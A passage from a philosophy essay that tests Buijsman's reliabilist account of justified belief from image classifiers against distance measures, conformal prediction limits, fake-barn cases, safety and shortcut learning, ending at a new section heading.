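For the input condition, Buijsman suggests a distance function, a formula that takes two inputs and returns a number for how far apart they are. His example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted to explain an automated decision by finding the smallest change to a person's data that would have led to a different one. Their formula is a weighted Manhattan distance:

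d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| ÷ MAD_k

We divide the difference between the two inputs on each variable k by MAD_k, then add up the results. MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, measures how much the variable usually varies in a data set. To calculate it, we find the variable's median, then the median distance of its values from that median.

Suppose we describe photographs by two variables, tilt in degrees and brightness from 0 to 100. Five photographs in the data set have tilts of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 20. The median tilt is 4, and the five tilts differ from it by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 16 degrees. The median of those differences, called the median absolute deviation, is 2. The brightness values of the five photographs are 30, 40, 50, 70 and 90, which give a median absolute deviation of 20. The user's photograph has a tilt of 4 and a brightness of 50. Photograph A has the same brightness but a tilt of 10,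 and photograph B has the same tilt but a brightness of 80.

Without weights, A is at a distance of 6 and B at 30, so A is much closer. With weights, A is at 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and B at 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5, so B is closer. A six-degree change in tilt counts as large in the formula because tilt rarely varies in this data set. The one photograph tilted by 20 degrees has little effect because medians are not very sensitive to outliers.

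These weights create a difficulty that Buijsman doesn't discuss. He wants similarity to depend only on the inputs, not on the circumstances of the system's training or use. But the median absolute deviations come from a data set, usually the training data. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs therefore cannot calculate this distance. If the developers had collected photographs taken at many angles, with a median absolute deviation of 12 degrees, A would be at a distance of 0.5 instead of 3, and closer than B. Whether A belongs to the range would then depend on which photographs the developers happened to collect. Taking the weights from another data set would require a reason to prefer it.

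Other distance formulas give different rankings, and *FOCUS* (2019), a method for producing the same kind of explanation, works with several of them. For example, two neighbouring pixels might each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, as neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be about equally bright. In one altered image both pixels are one unit brighter, and in another one pixel is a unit brighter and its neighbour a unit darker. Both images are the same distance from the original by the unweighted Manhattan measure (2) and by the Euclidean, or straight-line, measure (about 1.41). The Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlation, is about 1.03 for the first image and 4.47 for the second, because neighbouring pixels rarely change in opposite directions. Cosine distance compares only the proportions between pixel values, so the distance between an image and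 a copy twice as bright is zero.

Wachter and colleagues offered their formula only as a starting point for others to refine for the subject and the task. One advantage of the formula is that it favours changes to a few variables, which are easier to explain to the person concerned. That advantage is irrelevant to choosing a range, because we have no reason to think that two photographs are more alike when they differ in a few pixels than when they differ slightly in all of them.

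### Where pixel distances go wrong

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives two examples in which the distance between images does not match the distance between situations, both involving a classifier that detects Covid-19 from chest x-rays. In one, the patient stands a few centimetres to the side. The situation has hardly changed, but the pixels no longer line up, so the distance between the two x-rays may be very large. In an extreme case, where a row of pixels alternates between black and white, moving it sideways by one pixel changes every value by the maximum amount. By comparison, the adversarial changes that Szegedy and colleagues made averaged less than 1% of that maximum.

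In Vandenburgh's other example, a patient does not have Covid, but someone has hacked the hospital's records and made her x-ray identical to the x-ray of a patient who does have it. The distance between the two images is zero, but an ordinary day at the hospital would have to be very different for this to happen.

The two examples damage Buijsman's proposal to different degrees. The shifted patient shows that pixel distance can leave out cases that clearly belong in the range. The hacked x-ray is a problem only when the belief is about something beyond the image. A user who believes that a picture contains a dog is still right if someone planted the picture, but a doctor who believes that her patient has Covid is wrong if the x-ray is forged. A distance between images cannot be enough for the doctor, because whether she is right depends on facts outside the image. Buijsman could reply that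 forged records are not plausible, but whether they are depends on how often people hack hospitals.

We could instead use human perception to measure similarity. Kamberov, in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (2025), starts from a definition by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Two inputs are indiscriminable to a person at a given time if she cannot then activate the relevant knowledge that they are distinct. Kamberov calls such inputs Doppelgängers and argues that there is no evidence that pixel distances can fully account for them. People easily distinguish most known adversarial images from the originals, even though the pixel distances are small. Conversely, someone may miss a large change in a part of a picture she isn't paying attention to.

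Under Weber's law, a classic finding about perception, the smallest difference that people notice is proportional to the strength of the stimulus, so a fixed cutoff in brightness would not work. If the proportion is 10%, people notice a difference of 5 units at a brightness of 20 but not at 100. Like similarity, indiscriminability need not carry over from one pair to the next. For example, people cannot distinguish 100 from 109, or 109 from 118, but they can distinguish 100 from 118.

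Kamberov defines a perceptual distance between two inputs by counting the steps from one to the other, where each step joins two inputs that the person cannot tell apart. If the smallest possible number of steps is n, the distance is n ÷ (1 + n). It is 1/2 for Doppelgängers, 2/3 for inputs two steps apart, and 1 if no chain of steps connects them. In the brightness example, four steps of just under 10% go from 100 to only about 146, so reaching 150 takes five steps and the distance is 5/6.

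This measure handles the unnoticed change correctly, but it is hard to apply. It requires knowing which pairs of images a person can tell apart, and Kamberov supplies a mathematical framework, not a list of such pairs. Counting only Doppelgängers would also make the range too narrow, because Buijsman wants to include faces and hammers that look visibly different from the one in the picture. A wider range needs a limit on the number of steps, which the definition doesn't supply. Engineers could train a network to predict which images people find alike, but it would be wrong about some pairs, and someone would have to decide which pairs to test it on.

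An earlier report by the same author suggests that no distance in the mathematical sense may fit human judgments of similarity. A distance must be the same in both directions, and going directly from x to z must never be longer than going through y. Kamberov (2024), in *Golyadkin's Torment*, says that people's judgments of similarity often break one or both rules. This does only limited damage to Buijsman's proposal, because he only needs to compare each case with the actual one. He could fix the direction of comparison and do without distances between the other cases. He would still need a way to rank images by their similarity to the user's picture, and the pixel formulas do this badly.

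### How similar, and how plausible?

Similarity comes in degrees, and Buijsman doesn't say where the range should end. Suppose a classifier is right about 98% of the pictures tilted by less than 10 degrees from the user's, 90% of those tilted by less than 30, and 70% of those tilted by less than 60. Whether it is reliable then depends on where the range ends. Buijsman concludes from examples that the range should be reasonably large but not too large. A range that is too wide would judge a bird in its nest partly by how it responds to cardboard cutouts in a laboratory, and one that is too narrow would make adding count as a reliable way to work out 2 × 2. This is a sensible way to develop a theory, but because it uses our verdicts about justification to set the size of the range, the range cannot independently support those verdicts.

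*Reliabilism and Defeat* suggests replacing the cutoff with a gradual scale. In one of its examples, Mr. Magoo estimates the height of a distant tree. In one version, there is a small probability that he would have made a mistake if the tree had been a few centimetres taller. In another, the probability is slightly higher, but the tree would have to be a few centimetres taller still. His belief seems about equally justified in both versions. The paper concludes that we should weigh similarity against probability, so that an unlikely mistake in a very similar case counts about as much as a slightly likelier one in a slightly less similar case. This would be one way to set the weights that Beddor's weighted version of reliabilism needed, although the paper gives no formula for weighing the two.

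We need to know how likely images are, as well as how close they are, because we can't calculate a success rate over a set of possible images until we decide how much each one counts. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If each can stay the same or change by one unit in either direction, there are up to 3^150,528 nearby images, and almost all of them are the original with invisible noise added. If every image counted equally, these would far outnumber the photographs of other dogs and almost entirely determine the success rate.

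Buijsman uses "plausible" in more than one way. He excludes a face with a third eye, so a plausible image seems to need only to show something that could exist. Elsewhere he speaks of probable changes, and a change can be probable in one place and improbable in another. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS, another respiratory disease, for Covid. Suppose it outputs "Covid" for every patient with either disease and for nobody else. In a hospital with one SARS patient for every 100 Covid patients, about 99% of these outputs are correct. In a hospital with 50 SARS patients for every 100 Covid patients, only about 67% are correct, even though the x-rays of the two diseases look equally similar in both hospitals.

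If plausibility means that an x-ray could exist, the range is the same in both hospitals, and a doctor in the first could lose justification because of a disease she almost never sees. If it means that an x-ray is likely to turn up, the verdicts differ as they should, but they depend on where people use the system. Vandenburgh accepts this dependence. On his account, the possibility that a patient has SARS is close only if it is probable enough given the output. Buijsman says his own measure does not depend on how people use the process, which is hard to reconcile with giving the two doctors different verdicts.

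Buijsman's bird example also fits badly with his ban on choosing the range by success. Some young birds recognize a parent by a red spot on its beak. Buijsman would test them on beaks of different shapes and in different light but not on beaks with green spots, because the process relies on red. Vandenburgh describes a Covid detector, based on work by DeGrave and colleagues, that learned to rely partly on the amount of space above the patient's shoulders, since this differed between the collections that supplied the healthy and the infected x-rays. If we may exclude changes to whatever a process relies on, we may exclude x-rays with different spacing. That would protect a bad classifier, since the detector goes wrong on those x-rays. Buijsman also excludes green spots because they don't occur in nature. This second reason avoids the problem, because x-rays with different spacing do occur.

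A range based on inputs and outputs also leaves out what else the user knows. In the main example of *Reliabilism and Defeat*, Una and Bianca each measure the temperature on Mars with a reliable thermometer and believe the reading. Bianca then takes another reading that disagrees with her first and ignores it. Her belief seems to lose its justification, although she still holds it for the same reason as Una. Similarly, two users might see the output "dog" for the same picture, and one might ignore a second classifier's output of "wolf". Buijsman's two conditions give both users the same range and so the same verdict.

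*Reliabilism and Defeat* responds by comparing whole states of mind and their causes, including evidence that the person ignored. Beliefs held despite a contrary reading are true only about half the time, so Bianca's belief is unjustified. But this flexible notion of similarity also counts some bad beliefs as justified. Suppose someone believes that a speaker's remark was dumb because they dislike him. Their belief would become justified if they received good evidence that the remark was dumb and ignored it. The paper therefore requires a belief to be reliable both among beliefs with similar causes and among beliefs in similar states of mind, with a shared explanation for both kinds of reliability. Buijsman could add a similar requirement, but then similarity of input and output would no longer determine which cases matter.

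### Estimating reliability near a single picture

Even with a good measure of similarity, a tester would have to find enough test images inside the range, and each user's picture would need a different set. Hoeffding's inequality requires 740 images for a margin of five percentage points. If 1% of the tester's images are similar enough to the user's picture, she needs about 74,000 images in all.

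*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a cleverer method could get more out of the same data when the predictions are numbers, such as how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. A doctor gives each patient a range of values, say 10 to 15 units, and wants it to contain the true result 95% of the time. A standard method called split conformal prediction achieves this on average. It uses half of the past patients to build a prediction rule and the other half to measure the rule's errors. If there are 99 patients in the second half, the doctor takes the 95th smallest error and extends each prediction by that amount in both directions. The method assumes only that past and new patients come from the same distribution.

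The 95% is an average over patients. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's statements could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older ones. A patient would prefer a guarantee for people exactly like her, but earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showed that, without further assumptions, a method can guarantee 95% for every individual only if its intervals are infinitely long on average. A classifier that outputs a list of possible labels would similarly have to give lists too long to be useful.

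We can see why by imagining two worlds that differ only in what happens to patients with one exact combination of age, history and symptoms. If that combination is rare enough, the doctor's past patients will almost certainly not include it, and her data will look the same in both worlds. A method that works in every possible world must allow for either outcome. Strictly, the result applies to inputs that have no chance of occurring twice. There are finitely many digital images, but so many that a test set will practically never contain the user's exact picture.

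We can get around this by assuming that outcomes change gradually from one input to the next, so that nearby cases are evidence about the actual one. For an image classifier, this means assuming that similar images are about equally likely to be labeled correctly. Adversarial images show that this assumption can fail badly when we measure similarity in pixels.

Barber and colleagues next asked whether a guarantee could hold for every subgroup above a certain size, such as a tenth of all patients. A simple method is to demand fewer errors overall. An overall error rate of 0.5% means 50 errors among 10,000 patients, so even if all 50 fall in one subgroup of 1,000, that subgroup's error rate is only 5%. But this method makes the intervals very wide, and their main theorem is that no method that protects every subgroup of that size can do essentially better. By the same arithmetic, a classifier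 with 95% overall accuracy could be only 50% accurate on some tenth of the images. To guarantee at least 95% accuracy on every tenth, its overall accuracy must be at least 99.5%.

On Buijsman's view, a user's belief can still be justified, since a process can be reliable without anyone knowing it. He also doesn't need a guarantee for one exact picture, because his range is a set of similar cases. But the theorem limits what a designer can promise a user about her own picture on the basis of a test score.

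Testers can guarantee more if they choose the groups in advance. They might divide photographs into 20 groups by lighting and angle and measure accuracy in each. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,340 images per group, or about 26,700 in all, are enough to keep the chance that any of the 20 scores is off by five percentage points or more to at most 5%. Testing that many images is feasible, but each score is still an average over a whole group.

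Testers can also divide the images by label. If they calibrate a classifier's list of possible labels on held-out pictures of hammers, the list will include "hammer" for at least 95% of new pictures that show one. But a user who has just read "hammer" needs to know how often images given that label show a hammer, so the testers must count those separately. The two figures give her estimates for both parts of Buijsman's content condition, but not yet for pictures similar to hers.

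Barber and colleagues offer a method that comes closer to what Buijsman wants. They observe that a patient will mainly care about people similar to her, not about every odd subgroup that someone could define. So they restrict the guarantee to certain kinds of group, such as all the patients within some distance of a given patient, and adapt split conformal prediction to provide it. How wide the intervals must be depends on how flexible the permitted groups are, which Barber and colleagues measure by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that such groups can divide in every possible way. Others make assumptions about the data instead. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method by Zhang and Candès that gives approximate guarantees if the scores it uses to compare predictions with outcomes follow a mixture of distributions.

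The distance-based method takes the measure of distance as given. If that measure compares pixels, the guarantee for "similar" x-rays may not cover an x-ray of the same patient standing a few centimetres to the side.

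## Correct answers that depend on luck

A classifier can be right about nearly every image in a range by luck. Suppose all the pictures similar to the user's show dogs on grass, and the classifier outputs "dog" whenever a picture contains a lot of green. Its success rate over those pictures is high only because they happen to include no other animals on grass. Buijsman doesn't want such a success rate to justify anyone's belief, so he requires reliability that is not accidental. The requirement comes from a dispute among reliabilists about two people who identify barns.

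### Fortuna and Athena

In 1976 Goldman described a driver in an area full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. The driver happens to look at one of the few real barns and correctly believes that it is a barn. Many philosophers deny that he knows this, because he could easily have been looking at a façade.

Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, use an area containing both real barns and barn façades to ask what makes a belief justified. The real barns are all yellow, and the façades are other colours. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday, a yellow one, and now takes every yellow building for a barn. Athena has long experience of barns and recognizes them by their general look, so here she repeatedly mistakes façades for barns.

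If the area has 10 real barns and 90 façades, Fortuna forms 10 beliefs that something is a barn, all of them true. Athena forms 100, of which 10 are true. A reliabilist who counted only local buildings would call Fortuna justified and Athena unjustified, and Henderson and Horgan think this is backwards. They think we want justified beliefs to come from processes that people have refined in light of past successes and failures. Athena's way of recognizing barns has been refined like this, while Fortuna's depends on a single building.

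Henderson and Horgan conclude that a process must be transglobally reliable, meaning reliable across a wide range of possible worlds that people could experience much as they experience this one. Athena's process meets this standard because, in most such worlds, things that look like barns to an experienced eye are barns. Fortuna's process does not meet it because most of those worlds contain red barns and yellow houses.

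Henderson and Horgan (2013) also say in *Risk sensitive animal knowledge* that good training makes a person's or an animal's perception automatically sensitive to information about risks, which they call modulational control. If Athena noticed that one "barn" had no sides, she would presumably look harder at the next. An ordinary image classifier's internal numbers stay fixed after training, so a thousand façades would not change how it classified the next image until its developers retrained it. On Henderson and Horgan's view, then, someone else would have to supply the control, perhaps developers who monitor the system's errors.

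### Graham's reply

The philosopher Peter Graham agreed in 2014 that Fortuna is unjustified but denied that justification requires success in many possible worlds. Some birds recognize mates by beak colour, which works where they live but would fail in many other environments. Graham thinks such perception still justifies beliefs. Image classifiers are in the same position, since even a very good one depends on regularities in the photographs of its time and place.

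It is also unclear what "most" possible worlds means. Henderson and Horgan accept that nobody can count them, because there are infinitely many. If we list infinitely many environments so that good and bad ones alternate, the share of good ones approaches 50% as the list goes on. If we list the same environments with nine good ones before each bad one, the share approaches 90%. A success rate across all of them therefore has no fixed value, so transglobal reliability can't be the kind of ratio that engineers estimate.

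Graham traces Fortuna's problem to how she acquired a reliable process. She picked up the colour rule from one building, and it suited her surroundings only by luck. The bird's reliance on beak colour is just as local, but natural selection favoured it because it worked. Graham accuses Henderson and Horgan of assuming that merely local reliability must be accidental. He requires only that a process be non-accidentally reliable in normal conditions, and Athena meets this requirement because her process works well in the conditions that shaped it.

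In another 2014 paper, *Against Inferential Reliabilism*, Graham applies this idea to Norman, the clairvoyant who reliably has true beliefs about where the President is. In Graham's version, Norman gets the power by accident at age four, through a random mutation or a neurosurgeon's prank, and never gets feedback on whether his beliefs are right. They are true in the actual world and in nearby possible ones, but Graham still calls them unjustified because the power has the wrong sort of origin.

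His second example, a girl called Normala, is closer to the classifier's user. Normala sees that a surface is round, and a mutation makes this belief cause a true belief about where the President is. Her first belief is justified and the step to the second is reliable, but that step exists by a fluke. The user also starts from a justified belief, that the screen displays "dog", and moves to a belief about the picture. Suppose someone had set the classifier's internal numbers by rolling dice, and by coincidence it labelled 95% of photographs correctly. By Graham's reasoning, trusting that classifier would be no better than Normala's step. Training removes this kind of luck because it changes the numbers in response to errors.

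Lyons also requires that processes like Norman's come from learning and innate constraints. Graham objects that Lyons never explains why origins matter. If two classifiers have the same internal numbers, one from training and one from dice, they will give the same outputs for every image. A reliabilist who says that only the trained one justifies its user's beliefs has added a requirement beyond reliability and needs a reason for it. One possible reason is that training gives us grounds to expect the classifier to keep performing as it has. But those grounds are part of our evidence, and Goldman's theory was supposed to work even for people who have no such evidence.

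### How large is the façade region?

Buijsman agrees with Graham that Fortuna is unjustified, but his explanation depends on how far the range of inputs similar to hers extends. If the range lies entirely within the façade region, her process is reliable over it, and she is unjustified because this reliability is accidental. He thinks the range more likely extends beyond that region, because a barn in another colour is only a small change to the input. Fortuna's rule misses red barns, so her process would be unreliable over the wider range, and she would be unjustified for that reason rather than because of luck.

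Fortuna relies on yellow much as Buijsman's young birds rely on a red spot, and Buijsman doesn't test the birds on green spots. The difference has to be that there are red barns but no parent birds with green spots.

For Athena, the size of the region decides the matter. Suppose a fraction s of the barn-like buildings in her range belong to façade country, where one in ten is real, and all the others are real barns. Then

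reliability = (1 − s) + 0.1s = 1 − 0.9s.

If justification requires 90% reliability, Athena's beliefs are justified only when façade country makes up at most one ninth of the range. Her reliability falls to 55% when it makes up half the range and to 10% when it makes up all of it. Buijsman accepts that she is unlucky but justified in a small façade region, and that in a very large and varied one her process systematically misrepresents her surroundings and her beliefs are unjustified. He adds that nobody could blame her for those beliefs.

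This verdict fits poorly with Buijsman's input condition. A façade looks the same from the road in any county, so the inputs most similar to Athena's are the same at home and in façade country. If similarity alone determines which inputs count, driving across the border can't change whether she is justified. To make the region matter, Buijsman has to give more weight to the buildings she is likely to see, but he says his measure ignores where people use a process.

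Any verdict that depends on a region also changes when someone redraws it. Suppose Athena is looking at a real barn, the only barn-like building on its farm. The village around the farm has 2 real barns and 18 façades, and the county, including the village, has 382 real barns and the same 18 façades. Real barns make up 100% of the barn-like buildings on the farm, 10% in the village and 95.5% in the county. Nothing about Athena or the barn determines which boundary to use.

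*The Real Guide to Fake Barns* (Gendler and Hawthorne, 2005) suggests that our concept of knowledge, before philosophers shaped it, may never have consistently implied that Goldman's driver lacks knowledge. *Epistemic intuitions in fake-barn thought experiments* (2014) reports survey evidence that also gives some reason for caution about that verdict. Older participants were less inclined than younger ones to attribute knowledge in such cases, and adding more fakes did not make participants less inclined to do so, whereas a ratio of true to false beliefs would fall with each added façade. These judgements are about knowledge, so they don't refute Buijsman's view of justification, but they make façade cases a weak basis for deciding how large a range should be.

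### Safety and ratios

Safety is a different way to exclude luck. In Timothy Williamson's version, a person in case α is safe from error in believing that a condition C holds if and only if there is no case close to α in which she falsely believes that C holds. In other words, for every case β close to α,

if she believes in β that C holds, then C does hold in β.

A single error in a close case makes a belief unsafe, even when the success rate is high. If a user would believe "there is a dog" in 1,000 close cases and be wrong in one, her success rate is 99.9% but her belief is not safe. Misses, however, can lower the success rate without affecting safety. In the hammer example, the classifier's 43 misses lowered its success rate under Buijsman's content condition to 55%. They don't affect the safety of a belief that a picture contains a hammer, because the user doesn't hold that belief in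 those cases. Only the three false outputs of "hammer" could make it unsafe.

A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Surprisingly, Fortuna's beliefs may well be safe. As Graham points out, her colour rule would still lead her to true beliefs in nearby worlds where she used it. Norman's beliefs are true in nearby worlds too. But someone can acquire by pure luck a process that makes her beliefs safe, so safety can't be what Buijsman means by non-accidental reliability.

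Safety doesn't settle Goldman's case easily either. When the driver thinks "that is a barn", his belief is about one particular building, which could not easily have been a façade. Many philosophers therefore also consider similar beliefs he might have formed by the same method, including beliefs about the façades down the road. Bernecker (2020), in *Against global method safety*, argues that this wider condition is too strict, partly because the same method can produce a safe general belief and an unsafe specific one. Suppose a classifier outputs "husky" for huskies and malamutes, but never for anything that isn't a dog. When a user relies on that output, her belief that the picture shows a dog is safe, even though her belief that it shows a husky is not. If errors about huskies count against every similar belief, she doesn't know that the picture shows a dog either.

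Vandenburgh uses safety to argue that reliable classifiers can fail to give knowledge. In his first example, someone looks at a clock that stopped at 8:14, and it happens to be 8:14. Her belief is true, and clocks are generally reliable, but she would have believed the same thing a minute later, when it was false. The Blue Bus case involves no broken instrument. A company runs 80% of a city's buses, and a court concludes from that figure alone that one of its buses caused a particular crash. Conclusions of this kind would be right far more often than wrong, but they have no connection to the crash itself.

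A classifier can get its accuracy from background statistics in the same way. If 2% of patients have a disease, a system that outputs "healthy" for everyone is right 98% of the time without detecting anything. Vandenburgh concludes that users should not fully trust a classifier merely because it is reliable. In his view, people should believe something without further inquiry only if they are in a position to know it.

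Buijsman is writing about justification, so he can accept all of this and still say that a user is justified but lacks knowledge. It is harder to say whether useful classifiers can meet the standard of safety. The standard is less demanding on Vandenburgh's account, where only sufficiently probable possibilities count as close. But applying a probability threshold to each possibility separately counts too many outputs as safe. Suppose a Covid detector also outputs "Covid" for 20 rare diseases, each of which accounts for 1.5% of those outputs. With a threshold of 2%, none of the diseases is a close possibility, so a correct output counts as safe even though 30% of the "Covid" outputs are wrong. If we combined the diseases into one possibility, "some disease other than Covid", the same output would be unsafe. The verdict would depend on how we group the errors, much as reliability depends on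 how we describe a process.

### What classifiers rely on

Fortuna's colour rule resembles what engineers call a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right label in the training data but has no causal connection to it. Vandenburgh's main example is the Covid detector that relies partly on the space above patients' shoulders. The example is based on a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, in which the x-rays of uninfected patients came from a US National Institutes of Health collection and those of infected patients came from a collection on GitHub.

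Ordinary testing can't reveal the shortcut, because the test images come from the same two collections. The table compares two imaginary detectors, one that uses only the lungs and one that uses only the space above the shoulders.

| Lungs | Space above the shoulders | Detector using the lungs | Detector using the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | Typical of infected patients' x-rays | Correct | Correct |
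| Healthy | Typical of healthy patients' x-rays | Correct | Correct |
| Healthy | Typical of infected patients' x-rays | Correct | Wrong |
| Infected | Typical of healthy patients' x-rays | Correct | Wrong |

If the test set contains only the first two combinations, both detectors score 100%. To tell the detectors apart, someone has to find or make x-rays with the other two combinations. DeGrave and colleagues first used methods that highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output. They then made images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and performance was worse on these.

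The real detector relied only partly on the space above the shoulders, so not all of its correct outputs were lucky. The experiment is still good evidence of luck because the combination it tested is quite ordinary. In a hospital that x-rays everyone in the same position, healthy patients' images will have the same background features as infected patients' images. If half the patients there were infected, the accuracy of a detector that used only the space would fall to chance, because the space would carry no information about infection.

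Vandenburgh's other example of a shortcut is less clear. A classifier identifies gulls by the water behind them, and would label a warbler in front of the same water "gull". He counts its correct outputs as unsafe, because replacing the bird gives a similar case in which the output is wrong. But suppose that at some lake only 2 of every 1,000 birds photographed in front of water are warblers and the rest are gulls. By his own probability standard, a warbler is hardly a close possibility there, so the output "gull" is safe even though the classifier never uses the bird. Bernecker's condition fits this case better. He holds that knowledge requires an explanatory relation between what a person believes and the fact that her method leads her to believe it. The gull classifier seems to lack such a relation, however rare warblers are at the lake.

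Evidence that an irrelevant feature influences a classifier is not enough to show that its outputs are lucky. Vandenburgh gives a small mathematical example. A system has to determine whether x is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant y, which is 0 or 1. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and outputs 1 when z is greater than 0.5. If x is 0, then z is 0. If x is 1, then z is either 1 or 1.3, depending on y. The system is therefore always right, although an explanation of its output for x = y = 1 would reasonably list y as an influence. What matters is whether changing the irrelevant feature can produce a wrong output, and images like those of DeGrave and colleagues test this directly.

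### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that classifiers rely partly on patterns that people can't perceive. They changed images very slightly so that a classifier mislabelled them, for example giving the label "dog" to an image that still looked like a horse. They then trained a new classifier on the altered images, using the mistaken labels. Although those labels would look wrong to a person, the new classifier labelled unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance.

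It could do so only if the slight changes contained something that is also associated with dogs in real photographs. On this account, the altered horse has the outline of a horse and a faint pattern typical of dog pictures, and the classifier bases its label on the pattern. Grote and colleagues call this the predominant interpretation of why adversarial attacks succeed.

Cameron Buckner argued from this work in 2020 that some adversarial failures may be artefacts of real patterns rather than mere mistakes. Similarly, the pitch of an ambulance siren drops as the ambulance drives past, although the siren itself hasn't changed. Someone who concluded that the siren was now playing a lower note would be wrong, but the drop is a predictable effect of the ambulance's motion, and a person who understands it can tell from it that the ambulance is moving away. If a classifier's errors on altered images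 are like this, they come from sensitivity to something real.

This weakens the argument that a classifier fooled by invisible changes must have been matching noise and was right only by luck. But its correct outputs may still depend on luck, because a real pattern can be a shortcut. For example, the space above the shoulders predicted infection in the two collections. An invisible pattern might come from the anatomy of dogs or from the kind of camera that dog owners tend to use, and only the anatomical pattern would be likely to last. Grote and colleagues point out that, unless a shortcut is obvious, researchers often know too little about the causes at work to say whether a pattern makes a classifier more or less robust. This is even harder to judge when nobody can see the pattern.

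### Do errors on altered images show luck?

Under Williamson's definition of safety, a classifier's errors on altered images often do not show that its correct outputs were lucky. Suppose the user's picture shows a dog and the classifier outputs "dog". A tester then alters the picture slightly, and the output becomes "ostrich". In the altered case the user would falsely believe that there is an ostrich, but only false beliefs that there is a *dog* count against the safety of her original belief. An altered picture of a horse that gets the label "dog" is a more serious threat, because it would give her the same belief when it is false. A tester who starts from correctly labelled dogs and looks for changes that remove the label is therefore testing something other than safety in Williamson's sense. Such failures can matter under the wider condition that Bernecker criticizes, which includes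 false beliefs in similar propositions. They also count as misses in Buijsman's ratio if they are plausible enough to belong in the range.

Even the altered horse threatens safety only if it is a close possibility, and Vandenburgh argues that it usually isn't. People can be fooled too, by a skilled liar or by a mule painted to look like a zebra, but we still think visitors to ordinary zoos know that they are looking at zebras. He says safety depends on whether people are using the classifier in a place where attacks are likely enough. If they are, even a belief about an untouched picture can be unsafe, because an altered picture could easily have produced the same label. One remedy is to keep attackers from reaching the classifier's inputs, which doesn't require changing the classifier.

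Vandenburgh's comparison supports his conclusion about safety, but it doesn't settle where the classifier's correct answers come from. A visitor who identifies a zebra by its stripes is using a real feature of zebras, and the painted mule misleads the visitor because it has been given stripes too. An altered image may instead reveal that a classifier was using something unrelated to what it is classifying, as the x-rays with exchanged backgrounds did. Errors on altered images are therefore evidence of luck when they identify the feature behind the correct outputs and we have reason to think that its link to the label is fragile. An error rate alone doesn't show which feature the classifier used or whether that feature's link to the label is fragile.

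### What would make reliability non-accidental?

Buijsman leaves a full account of non-accidental reliability to future work, but he suggests that a classifier's reliability is non-accidental when it results from training. For example, a system trained mostly on white men's faces is reliable for such faces because of that training.

Training distinguishes this system from one whose weights were set at random. But training also explains why the Covid detector succeeds on images from its two collections, since it rewarded the use of any difference between them. If every success that training explains is non-accidental, then success through shortcuts is non-accidental too, and requiring non-accidental success no longer excludes the cases that seem to make the requirement necessary.

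A defender of Buijsman could say that training shaped the detector only for those two collections, so any success in a new hospital would be an accident. That answer works if infected patients in the new hospital have the same spacing by coincidence, but it is less convincing if they have it for a lasting reason, such as staff everywhere x-raying very ill patients in bed with a portable machine. The detector's success would then not be a coincidence, even though it would still not be using the lungs.

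Fortuna's case can be changed in the same way. If a local law required owners to paint real barns yellow and forbade that colour on façades, the link between colour and barns would be stable, and her rule would keep working as long as the law was in force. She would still be lucky to have adopted the rule after seeing one barn. Someone who had learned it by checking hundreds of buildings would not be lucky in that way, even if the colours had no common explanation. Anyone giving an account of non-accidental reliability has to say whether justification requires a stable link, a suitable history of learning, or both. Buijsman's appeal to training covers only the history of learning.

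## Setting the range by normal or intended use

Graham uses a process's history of learning to exclude luck and also to decide where the process has to be reliable. He argues that it has to be reliable in normal circumstances, the ones in which it acquired its function. This view is the main rival to counting similar inputs. In *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012), he argued that a belief has the kind of justification he calls entitlement when the process behind it is working normally and has the function of reliably forming true beliefs.

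### How a process gets its normal circumstances

"Function" here means purpose. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function. Graham, in *Warrant, functions, history*, explains the difference by feedback. People have hearts because pumping blood benefits them, while the noise does not help explain why hearts exist. In general, an effect is a function of a part of a system when the part produces the effect, the effect benefits the system, and the part exists or persists there because of that benefit. Normal circumstances are those in which all this happened, and any relevantly similar ones.

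Some young birds recognize a parent by the red spot on its beak. The spot marked parents in the nests of earlier generations, so the nest is the normal setting, and mistakes about painted cardboard in a laboratory don't count against the chick's reliability. Failing to recognize parents with green spots wouldn't count either, because no such parents were around when the recognition process acquired its function. Graham explains this exclusion better than Buijsman, who could exclude green spots only by calling them implausible.

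Graham adds that a process can work normally outside its normal circumstances. A surgeon might remove a heart and keep it beating in a dish with electrical wires. It would beat exactly as it should, without pumping any blood. By the same reasoning, a chick that takes the cardboard for its parent has a false but justified belief. Buijsman seems to treat this chick as he treats Athena in a very large façade region, as blameless but not justified.

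For classifiers, this means that Graham's range stays the same whatever the input. Suppose a classifier's normal circumstances are daylight, where it labels 98% of photographs correctly, and it labels 40% of night photographs correctly. A user who reads the label of a night photograph is using the same process as everyone else, and it is working as usual, so on Graham's view her belief is as well justified as a daytime user's. Graham calls this sort of justification prima facie in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, meaning that contrary evidence could remove it, but she can't see the picture and has no such evidence. Anyone who thinks her belief is unjustified has a reason to prefer a range of similar inputs.

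Graham's account also comes close to choosing the range by success, since normal circumstances are those in which the process worked. If a teacher only ever sets the problem 2 × 2 and praises the right answer, a pupil who adds the numbers instead of multiplying them will keep doing so because it works, and 2 × 2 will be the normal circumstance for her method. To avoid calling that method reliable, Graham would have to count 2 × 3 and 3 × 3 as relevantly similar circumstances. So he too needs a standard of similarity, although he applies it to the circumstances that shaped the process and Buijsman applies it to the present input.

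### Does a classifier have a function?

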